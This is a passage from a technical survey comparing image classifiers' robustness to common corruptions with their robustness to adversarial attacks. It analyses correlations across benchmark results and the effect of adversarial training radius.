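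Fawzi and colleagues also studied a partly random attacker, who gets *m* random directions and may combine them in any proportions. The shortest harmful combination is about √(*n*/*m*) times as long as the shortest harmful perturbation overall. When *m* is 1% of *n*, the factor is only 10, so an attacker limited to a small fraction of the dimensions is not much weaker.

They tested this on 1,000 images for each of several networks. When the attacker had 1% of the dimensions, the measured length was 1.04 times the predicted one for VGG-19, an ImageNet network from 2014, and 1.10 times for a small CIFAR-10 network. The proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat, and more so as *m* shrinks. The measurements go no lower than 1% of the dimensions, so they support the result for partly random attackers better than for a single random direction.

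The directions need not look like noise. In one demonstration, the attacker could only add copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions, sizes and strengths. An invisible mixture of these words changed the predicted label.

### From pixel noise to snow and fog

The theorem applies most directly to Gaussian noise, which is only one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The match is imperfect even for Gaussian noise, because the benchmark's files are compressed JPEGs. Ford and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise and tested it at the highest severity. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise directly and 10% on the published files, although the two versions look almost the same.

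Snow, fog and elastic warping have fewer settings than a picture has colour values, and the partly random attacker gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose again that an attacker can tune the intensities of 900 snowflakes, in a picture with 150,528 colour values. If the flakes behave like random directions, the shortest harmful combination is √(150,528/900), or about 13, times as long as the shortest harmful change to the pixels. A random combination has to be √900, or 30, times as long as that. For a distortion with four settings, it would have to be only twice as long. By this reasoning, the gap between random and optimised versions of a distortion grows with the number of settings, not the number of pixels. This is only a rule of thumb because, unlike random directions, snowflakes cover small patches and can only brighten them.

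The isoperimetric inequality can also be applied to a distortion's settings instead of pixels. If software draws the settings from a bell curve and 1% of draws cause an error, then at least half of all draws are within 2.33 standard deviations of a harmful setting. That is comparatively close, since with 900 settings a typical draw is 30 standard deviations from the centre. The theorem gives an exact link between random snow and tuned snow made by the same program, but it does not connect ImageNet-C and ImageNet-UA scores, because the two benchmarks make their snow with different programs.

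Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of many corruptions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of rose hips under Gaussian noise, motion blur and increased saturation. Each corruption changes some colour value by 240 of the 255 possible steps, yet all three pictures still show rose hips. An error on the blurred picture is far from the original photograph, in one particular direction, and implies nothing about errors nearby. The adversarially trained model that Ford and colleagues tested even did worse than an ordinary one on fog and low contrast.

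Other theorems attempt to show that nearby errors are unavoidable by reasoning about photographs themselves instead of added noise. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine one such result. Suppose that the images of a class are spread over the space of all possible pictures with a density of at most *U*. Then the probability that the model mislabels an image of that class, or has an error within distance ε of it, is at least

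$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If the images were spread perfectly evenly, *U* would be 1, and at least 99.3% of them would be within 1 of an error. Real photographs of a class occupy a tiny part of the space, so *U* grows exponentially with the number of pixels and the guarantee becomes useless. Yet when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the same images at increasing resolutions, adversarial examples became steadily easier to make. They did not determine whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

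*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats these theorems as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Ford's use of the isoperimetric inequality avoids the difficulty because the tester generates the noise and knows that it is Gaussian.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Average-case and worst-case robustness are the two ends of a scale. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, defined the points in between with a single number, *q*. For an image *x* with label *y*, they take the loss ℓ of the model *h* over random perturbations δ and compute

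$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At *q* = 1, this measure is the ordinary average loss. As *q* grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the worst perturbation matters. Plain random sampling misses the rare large losses that dominate at high *q*, so Rice and colleagues use a sampling method that favours perturbations that cause high loss.

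The table gives their results for three CIFAR-10 networks when each colour value can change by up to 0.03. Lower numbers are better, and the worst-case changes come from PGD.

| Training | *q* = 1 | *q* = 10 | *q* = 100 | *q* = 1,000 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

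The adversarially trained network is the worst of the three at *q* = 1, but it beats the ordinary one at *q* = 10 and both others from *q* = 100 onwards. The network trained on random noise beats the ordinary one in every column.

The ordinary network's loss at *q* = 1,000 is still far below its worst-case loss, so the worst perturbations are very rare. If the estimate of 4.99 is accurate, then for at least some images the perturbations within a tenth of the worst loss fill less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰ of the allowed range. Sampling tends to underestimate the loss at high *q*, so the true share may be larger, but no corruption benchmark would include such perturbations by chance.

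Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with flips, small rotations, changes of scale and crops, which together have only a handful of settings. The highest loss of an ordinary network among 500 random transformations per image averaged about 3.9, compared with a worst case of 5.6. For 500 random noise patterns, the average was about 1.2, compared with a worst case of 18.1. This fits the rule of thumb that random and worst-case results are closer for distortions with few settings.

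However, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* argues that the exponent *q* is hard to interpret because its value has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model. The alternative is to set a tolerance, such as 1%, and count the images that the model classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. A dog photograph would then count as a success if the model misclassified it under one snow pattern in a thousand, but not if it misclassified it under nine hundred.

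In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared such measures with adversarial accuracy on 229 trained models. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for one network design, ResNet-18. The three noise columns include only images that the model labels correctly when clean.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right under noise up to 0.03 | Images with at least 99% of such noise patterns right | Right under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
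|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 94.9 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 46.3 |

After training on random noise, 94.9% of the images pass the 99% test, but none is classified correctly under AutoAttack. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on a strict probabilistic measure and still have zero worst-case accuracy. The link is much stronger in the other direction. PRBench found that adversarial training generally improves both kinds of robustness, while training aimed at random perturbations does little or nothing against strong attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that training on an average over random perturbations has not made classifiers robust enough to challenging perturbations.

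Leaving out images misclassified without noise favors the adversarially trained network, which has lower clean accuracy. Across all images, it classifies about 83.5% correctly with noise up to 0.03, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary network. It is more accurate only under heavier noise, such as 0.12, where it classifies about 79.5% correctly and the ordinary network 44.6%.

Recent theory brings average-case and worst-case training closer together, though they remain different. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that a model is right under random noise, and derives a training method from it. The bound is written in terms of the overlap between two distributions, one of pictures near the original and one of pictures that fool the model.

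The bound depends on the average loss under noise. With cross-entropy loss, every mistake has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.0069 guarantees that the model is right on at least 99% of noisy copies. The training method uses adversarial examples but gives less weight to those with the highest loss. In principle, the weights exactly offset the adversarial sampling, so the method minimises the average loss under noise. The method improved probabilistic robustness in the experiments, but the bound does not limit the loss under the worst perturbation.

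## How the two scores correlate across models

The theory permits almost any relationship between the two scores, so only measurements on trained models can show how closely they agree in practice.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) made one of the earliest comparisons in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, another also learned from photographs altered by ten common perturbations, and four more learned from adversarial examples, each using a different variant of PGD or its single-step version. These attacks all make small changes to pixel values, so none resembles the snow or JPEG attacks in ImageNet-UA.

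The score in this experiment is a model's accuracy on altered pictures divided by its clean accuracy, so a score of 1 means that the alteration doesn't change accuracy. The table gives the results for three of the six networks. In the last column, the attacker tuned the pictures against a different network from the one being tested.

| Training | Ten perturbations, average | PGD tuned to this network | PGD tuned to another network |
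|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| On all ten perturbations | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| On PGD examples | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

Training on the ten perturbations did not protect networks against attacks. The last column is the best evidence of this, because a score of 0.73 leaves plenty of room for improvement and there was none. The third column is weaker evidence, since a strong attack can reduce two networks to zero even if one is somewhat more robust. Adversarial training did not improve robustness to the ten perturbations either. Three of the four adversarially trained networks scored 0.85 on them, the same as the ordinary network, and the fourth scored 0.84. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

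The separate scores for each perturbation show something more complicated:

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Training on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Interference artefacts | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
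| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise and blur but substantially hurt performance on contrast, translation and brightness. The gains and losses happen to cancel, so "independent" fairly describes this particular average but not the individual perturbations.

The cancellation also depends on how many times each perturbation counts. If noise counted three times and blur four times in the average above, as they do in ImageNet-C, the ordinary network would score 0.83 and the PGD-trained one 0.88. Laugros and colleagues included only one noise and one blur so that related perturbations wouldn't dominate the score. They had found that a network trained on one kind of noise copes well with other kinds, and that the same is true of blur.

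A ratio to clean accuracy also hides some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. If two networks each keep 85% of their clean accuracy on blurred and noisy images, the one with lower clean accuracy makes more mistakes on those images.

### Measuring the correlation

The usual measure of how closely two scores move together is the correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

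Here $a_i$ is the corruption score of model *i*, $b_i$ is its score under attack, and bars denote averages over all models. The coefficient runs from −1 to +1, and unrelated scores give a value near 0. Lower mCE is better, so correlations involving mCE are reported with their sign reversed. A positive *r* therefore always means that models that do better on corruptions also tend to do better under attack.

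Across the six networks of Laugros and colleagues, the correlation between the average score on the ten perturbations and the score under PGD tuned to each network is about −0.6. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness conflict, because a single network produces most of the correlation. Five of the six have corruption scores of 0.84 or 0.85, while the sixth, which was trained on the perturbations, scores 0.97 on corruptions and near zero under attack. Adding several more networks of either type would change the correlation.

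### Six versions of ResNet-50

In the most direct comparison, published in 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues measured mCE and UA2 on six versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training. They also measured accuracy under unoptimised versions of the eight attacks. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are data augmentation methods, which alter or blend training images to make them more varied.

| Training | Accuracy under unoptimised attacks (%) | mCE (lower is better) | UA2 (higher is better) |
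|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, L2 up to 5 | 43.2 | 89.0 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity up to 8/255 | 40.6 | 85.1 | 10.0 |

mCE has a correlation of +0.93 with accuracy under the unoptimised attacks and −0.82 with UA2. Optimising the same eight distortions therefore turns strong agreement with ImageNet-C into strong disagreement. Accuracies under the unoptimised and optimised attacks also disagree, with a correlation of −0.86.

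The paper's caption to this table mistakenly reports a correlation between ImageNet-C and "optimised" attacks. The main text has "non-optimized", which fits the numbers.

The reversal comes from the difference between two groups of models. The four without adversarial training average an mCE of 68.2 and a UA2 of 3.2, while the two with it average 87.1 and 12.0. The adversarially trained models are worse on corruptions and better under attack. This gap between the groups accounts for all of the negative correlation. The differences within the groups, taken together, contribute a very slight positive correlation.

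Among the four models without adversarial training, the correlation between mCE and UA2 is +0.43, but four models are too few to show that corruption robustness and unforeseen robustness go together when adversarially trained models are excluded. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.98. Leaving out the ordinary ResNet-50 changes the correlation to −0.95, because DeepAugment has the best mCE and the worst UA2 of the remaining three, while Mixup has the worst mCE and the best UA2.

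For all six models, the same formula gives a range from −0.98 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the models are a random sample from one population. Kaufmann and colleagues instead picked one model for each of six training methods. The same methods could give a quite different coefficient with three adversarially trained models and twenty augmented ones, or the reverse.

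In the six rows, some ResNet-50s have a better mCE than others but a much worse UA2, so a low mCE doesn't guarantee a high UA2, even among models with the same architecture.

### A collection of 706 models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled a far larger collection in *OODRobustBench*. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning test conditions that differ from those in training. Of the 706 models, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks, 239 on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks, and 56 on ImageNet against L-infinity attacks. Another ten were trained on CIFAR-10 for robustness to attacks outside the Lp family, and only five for robustness to common corruptions. Almost all the models were therefore adversarially trained.

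The benchmark changes the test conditions in two ways, one of which is to change the pictures. It applies the 15 common corruptions at five severities and uses four "natural" variants of each test set, such as newly collected photographs or artistic renditions of the same objects. A model's overall score on the changed pictures is the mean of its average over all the corruptions and its average over the four natural sets.

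In the other, the pictures stay the same and the attack changes. There are six unforeseen attacks. Two are Lp attacks, one with a larger limit than in training and one with a different norm. ReColor shifts colours. StAdv warps the picture, and the Elastic attack in ImageNet-UA is adapted from it. The last two, PPGD and LPA, may change a picture in any way as long as a neural network's estimate of the visible difference stays small. Li and colleagues left out the ImageNet-UA attacks because they would need too much computation.

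They then fitted straight lines to predict one score from another and reported R², the share of the variation in the score being predicted that the line explains. With a single predictor, R² is the square of *r*, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no linear relationship. The "training attack" in the table is the type of attack each model was trained against.

| Score on ordinary test pictures | Score it should predict | Fit |
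|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted pictures | R² above 0.9 for most shifts |
| Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under the same attack on shifted pictures | R² above 0.9 for most shifts |
| Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy on shifted pictures, no attack | none evident on CIFAR-10, weak on ImageNet |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the training attack on shifted pictures | none evident on CIFAR-10, weak on ImageNet |
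| Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under other Lp attacks | R² above 0.7 |
| Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under ReColor | good |
| Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under PPGD, LPA or StAdv | low, near 0 in some cases |

One score predicts another well when the two measure similar things. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted pictures, and accuracy under one Lp attack predicts accuracy under another. The third row comes closest to showing how corruption and adversarial scores are related. It shows no evident link on CIFAR-10, but it uses the attack that the models were trained against. None of the regressions pairs accuracy on corrupted pictures with accuracy under unforeseen attacks.

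Some corruptions don't follow the first pattern. For noise, fog and contrast, R² is relatively low and falls further as weaker models are excluded, so the models that depart from the line are mostly the stronger ones. Adversarial training also strengthens the correlation. For CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, R² is about 0 among ordinary models and 0.84 among adversarially trained ones. The figure for ordinary models comes from an earlier study that transformed the accuracies before fitting the line, so the two values aren't strictly comparable, but the transformation is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

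These figures also depend on which models are included. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the models and took the other 187 from published work. For L2-trained CIFAR-10 models, the two groups fell along different lines when the attack changed, and removing either group improved the fit for the other.

Kaufmann and colleagues similarly found that Lp robustness only partly predicts UA2. The two rise together among adversarially trained models, but some models without adversarial training do well on UA2 with no Lp robustness. For example, one ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 4/255 but a UA2 of 19.2, higher than either adversarially trained ResNet-50.

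Li and colleagues also extended their lines to a hypothetical model with perfect accuracy under its training attack. For L-infinity training, the lines predict an average accuracy of only 52% under the six unforeseen attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This extrapolates far beyond any existing model, but it shows how slowly accuracy under unfamiliar attacks rises with accuracy on the usual adversarial benchmark.

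Corruptions and attacks can also interact in ways that neither test reveals alone. When an attacker starts from pictures that already have Gaussian noise, L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models are on average 9 points less accurate than when the attacker starts from clean pictures. For one published model, the drop is 46 points. Three other versions of the same method had no such drop, so the cause is probably in the details of that model's training.

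### Clean accuracy as a common cause

Clean accuracy is the most obvious factor that could make the two scores rise and fall together, since a photograph that a model gets wrong when clean usually counts against it in both tests.

This effect is strong in the ten ImageNet models for which Kaufmann and colleagues list both clean accuracy and UA2. The correlation between the two scores is +0.90 among the six models without adversarial training and +0.97 among the four with it. Across all ten it is only +0.35, because adversarially trained models have a higher UA2 than others with the same clean accuracy. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base both have a clean accuracy of 76.1%, but their UA2 scores are 1.6 and 22.3. Part of that gap is due to ConvNeXt's newer design.

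These correlations come from ten hand-picked models, which include those with the best combinations of scores and a few baselines. But the pattern explains much of the confusion about whether the two kinds of robustness go together. Corruption accuracy also rises with clean accuracy, so we should expect the corruption score and UA2 to rise together within either group, even if robustness to random snow gives no protection against tuned snow. Adversarial training moves the two scores in opposite directions because it raises accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy.

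The adversarially trained models are less accurate than the ordinary model on random distortions, but they are also less accurate on clean images. Dividing by clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues did, adjusts for the difference in clean accuracy. Under the unoptimised attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-50 has 55.2% accuracy, which is 73% of its clean accuracy. The L2-trained version has 43.2%, or 77% of its clean accuracy, and the L-infinity-trained version has 40.6%, or 74%. By this measure, the two adversarially trained models lose slightly less than the ordinary one.

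A more careful correction is effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Li and colleagues adapted:

$$R'(f) = R_{\mathrm{ood}}(f) - \beta\big(R_{\mathrm{id}}(f)\big)$$

$R_{\mathrm{id}}$ is the score of model *f* on ordinary test pictures, and $R_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is its score on shifted ones. Researchers fit a straight line, β, to a large group of models to predict the shifted score from the ordinary one. Subtracting this prediction from $R_{\mathrm{ood}}$ leaves the part that clean accuracy doesn't explain. Li and colleagues apply the same formula to accuracy under attack and call the result adversarial effective robustness.

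CARD-Deck, a combination of compressed networks built to withstand corruptions, has a clean accuracy of 96.5% on CIFAR-10. The line predicts 78.1% accuracy on shifted pictures, and CARD-Deck reaches 83.5%, so its effective robustness is 5.4 points. Another model, with a clean accuracy of 71.6%, has a predicted accuracy of 54.8% on shifted pictures and reaches 57.1%, so its effective robustness is 2.3 points. The two models differ by 26 points in accuracy on shifted pictures but by only 3 points in effective robustness.

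Effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the line, so values from different studies may not be comparable. A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate than a model with little, if the line predicted a much lower accuracy for the first model.

### Sixteen defences

One table in *OODRobustBench* reports both scores for sixteen CIFAR-10 defences, though the paper does not regress one on the other. The accuracy on shifted images covers both corruptions and natural variants, and the last column gives the average accuracy under the six unforeseen attacks.

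| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on shifted pictures (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Accuracy under unforeseen attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT with VR | 72.5 | 56.8 | 1.3 | 47.8 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 57.1 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| PAT, own distance | 82.4 | 66.3 | 1.4 | 33.6 |
| VR | 72.9 | 56.4 | 0.5 | 31.0 |
| MAAT, average | 86.8 | 70.7 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| MAAT, maximum | 84.0 | 68.1 | 1.8 | 30.0 |
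| ACL | 82.3 | 64.2 | −0.6 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary PGD training | 83.4 | 64.6 | −1.1 | 27.9 |
| MSD with REx | 78.0 | 59.9 | −0.7 | 26.1 |
| MAAT, random | 85.2 | 67.7 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| GAT-fs | 82.1 | 65.7 | 1.2 | 17.5 |
| Training on ReColor | 93.4 | 78.0 | 2.8 | 17.0 |
| GAT-f | 82.3 | 66.2 | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| Training on StAdv | 86.2 | 66.8 | −1.6 | 7.4 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

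PAT trains on attacks limited in size by an estimate of human perception, and VR adds a penalty meant to help with unfamiliar attacks. The three MAAT models were trained on several types of attack at once, and the two GAT models were trained on combinations of attacks. ACL, MSD with REx, and ordinary PGD training are built around Lp attacks. PLAT and CARD-Deck came from the top of a public ranking for robustness to common corruptions.

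The correlation between accuracy on shifted pictures and accuracy under unforeseen attacks is −0.79. The two models with the best accuracy on shifted pictures, CARD-Deck and PLAT, have zero accuracy under unforeseen attacks and only 1.0% and 0.1% under the ordinary L-infinity attack. PAT with VR has the best accuracy under unforeseen attacks and the second-worst on shifted pictures.

The results at both extremes need careful interpretation. The three PAT models have an advantage in this test because they were trained with the same kind of perceptual limit that PPGD and LPA use, so those attacks were not really unforeseen. The MAAT models have a similar advantage because they were trained on StAdv and ReColor. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

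The next table shows how the correlation changes with the choice of models. Its last three rows come from other tables in the same paper, which list twenty CIFAR-10 models and twenty ImageNet models trained against L-infinity attacks.

| Models | Number | Correlation between shifted accuracy and unforeseen robustness |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen defences | 16 | −0.79 |
| Without CARD-Deck and PLAT | 14 | −0.60 |
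| Without the three PAT models | 13 | −0.73 |
| Without all five | 11 | −0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks | 20 | +0.56 |
| The same without one outlier | 19 | +0.86 |
| Leading ImageNet models trained against L-infinity attacks | 20 | +0.89 |

The correlation is negative for a list of defences with different aims and strongly positive for models that share one aim. Models that share an aim differ mainly in quality, since some are larger, better designed or trained on more data, and the better ones tend to do better on everything. The CIFAR-10 outlier, a model trained with hypersphere embedding, has an unremarkable 66.9% accuracy on shifted images but 46.2% under unforeseen attacks, about the same as the best model in the list.

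Across the twenty ImageNet models, unforeseen robustness has the same correlation (+0.89) with accuracy under the training attack as with accuracy on shifted images. Someone who already knows how these models perform against the usual L-infinity attack would learn little more about their unforeseen robustness from their corruption scores. The unforeseen average also includes two Lp attacks, which makes it easier to predict from accuracy under the training attack.

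Across the sixteen defences, accuracy on shifted images correlates with accuracy under unforeseen attacks at −0.79, and clean accuracy accounts for most of this. Clean accuracy correlates with accuracy on shifted images at +0.98 and with accuracy under unforeseen attacks at −0.82. Replacing accuracy on shifted images with effective robustness weakens the correlation with unforeseen robustness to −0.32, and also excluding CARD-Deck and PLAT changes it to +0.33. With so few models, neither −0.32 nor +0.33 is distinguishable from zero.

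In these data, defences against attacks tend to reduce clean accuracy, while the best corruption defences in the table preserve it but do not improve robustness to attacks. This does not show that resistance to corruptions makes a model easier to attack.

### Newer evidence

A controlled experiment avoids comparing models that differ in many ways. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied whether networks become vulnerable when they have to pack many features into few dimensions. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, varying the layer's width. To check whether a narrower layer simply makes the network worse at everything, they measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and under L-infinity PGD at 2/255.

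| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

Corruption accuracy stays between 85% and 87% of clean accuracy at every width. Varying the width of the narrow layer changes corruption accuracy by 27 points, and the change in clean accuracy explains almost all of this. Accuracy under attack stays low and changes by only 2.3 points. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability to attack is not a general effect of reduced capacity.

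Yet the correlation between the last two columns is above +0.99, since both rise at every step. A correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, not how far one moves when the other does. As the corruption score rises from 50% to 77%, accuracy under attack improves by only about three times the typical variation between training runs, and the model is still wrong on more than 86% of attacked pictures. The experiment used an ordinary Lp attack, so it doesn't directly measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

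Results on other vision tasks are similar. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 76 models for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, and 61 for object detection, which finds and names objects. Its corruption score is a model's result on whichever corruption hurts it most, so it is closer to a worst case than mCE. Its adversarial score is the model's worst result under several attacks with 20 optimisation steps each.

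For segmentation, L-infinity attacks at 8/255 made almost every model fail completely, leaving too little variation in the scores to measure a correlation. Under L2 attacks, which were somewhat less destructive, the benchmark's corruption and adversarial scores had a positive but not strong correlation. Performance on ordinary images correlated strongly with performance under L2 attacks and to some extent with performance under corruptions, so a common cause could again explain part of the link. For object detectors, performance on ordinary images had only a weak positive correlation with performance under attack.

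## Adversarial training and the two scores

Among the six versions of ResNet-50, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on corruptions. Some earlier researchers found that it improves both. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training radius, which is the size limit on the attacks used in training.

### Two opposite findings

Ford and colleagues expected adversarial training to improve corruption robustness because they argue that the error rate in noise is linked to the distance to the nearest error. They tested the CIFAR-10 network published by Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

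This average covers 15 corruptions, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of the usual Gaussian noise and frost. The whole improvement comes from four of them. Accuracy rose by 29 points on frosted glass blur and by 16 to 24 points on the three kinds of noise. On the other eleven corruptions, the adversarially trained network averaged 81.9% and the ordinary one 83.4%.

Ford and colleagues could not repeat the test on ImageNet because they knew of no published network that was robust on that dataset. A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested two such networks on ImageNet-C and found large losses in accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

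| Network | Training | All 15 corruptions | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 39.2 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 45.0 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising layers | Adversarial | 35.0 | 4.6 | 9.3 |

Fog and contrast account for about half of the loss in each pair. Lower clean accuracy also matters. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with about 76% for the ordinary one. If corruptions reduced its accuracy by the same proportion as the ordinary network's, it would score 31.2% on ImageNet-C, so about eight of the ten lost points could come from its lower clean accuracy.

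The two studies agree better on individual corruptions than on averages. In both, an adversarially trained network gained on pixelation, JPEG compression and frosted glass blur and lost heavily on fog and contrast. The studies differ on noise, where Ford's CIFAR-10 network gained a lot and Rusak's ResNet-50 lost 8 to 11 points.

### How the training radius changes the result

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, noticed that earlier studies had used published robust models without adjusting the training radius. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, and 73.8% at 8/255, the radius usually chosen for resisting attacks.

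L2 training followed the same curve and peaked slightly higher. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all 15 corruptions and for four of them.

| L2 radius | All 15 | Gaussian noise | Frost | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 74.6 | 47.1 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 87.5 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
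| 0.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

Kireev and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Training against attacks makes a network steadier but lowers its clean accuracy, and corruption accuracy falls with it. At small radii the loss is small, with clean accuracy of 93.6% for the best L2-trained network and 95.1% for the ordinary one. At larger radii the loss outweighs the benefit. An L2 radius of 0.5, which is common in research on attacks, is already well past the peak.

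The best radius varies by corruption, from about 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise, while accuracy on fog, contrast and brightness is highest without adversarial training. The peak at 0.1 therefore depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. The three kinds of noise account for about two thirds of the gain at that radius. On the other twelve corruptions, average accuracy rises only from 80.1% to 83.8%.

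Corruption accuracy depends on more than the radius. At 8/255, Ford's network gained 4.6 points over ordinary training, while Kireev's lost 0.8. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings and to the networks, since Ford's was much wider. Small radii helped the wider design too, raising its corruption accuracy from 75.6% to 85.5%.

The gains are much smaller on ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth ImageNet category. The ordinary ResNet-18 scored 47.5% on the corrupted images, the best L-infinity-trained one 47.7% and the best L2-trained one 48.4%. The L2-trained network was slightly worse than the ordinary one at the mildest severity (70.1% against 70.9%) but better at the harshest (27.9% against 25.4%). The 0.9-point gain from L2 training could be real, but Kireev and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs on ImageNet-100.

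The best radius was chosen using the test corruptions, which could exaggerate the gains. Choosing it using the four extra corruptions instead gave the same radius in all but one case, and in that case the test accuracy did not change.

An unsuitable radius probably explains much of the ten-point loss that Rusak and colleagues measured. On large images, a better radius seems to remove the harm but add little benefit.

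### Why training on noise can overfit

Training on Gaussian noise takes less compute than adversarial training and also makes a network more robust, but it has a weakness that Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. They added noise with σ = 0.05 to every CIFAR-10 training image and then measured the loss at many noise levels. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on cleaner images than on images with the training noise.

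The cause is that nearly all noise patterns with the same σ have about the same length, σ√*n*. The average loss over the noise is therefore close to an average over the surface of a sphere:

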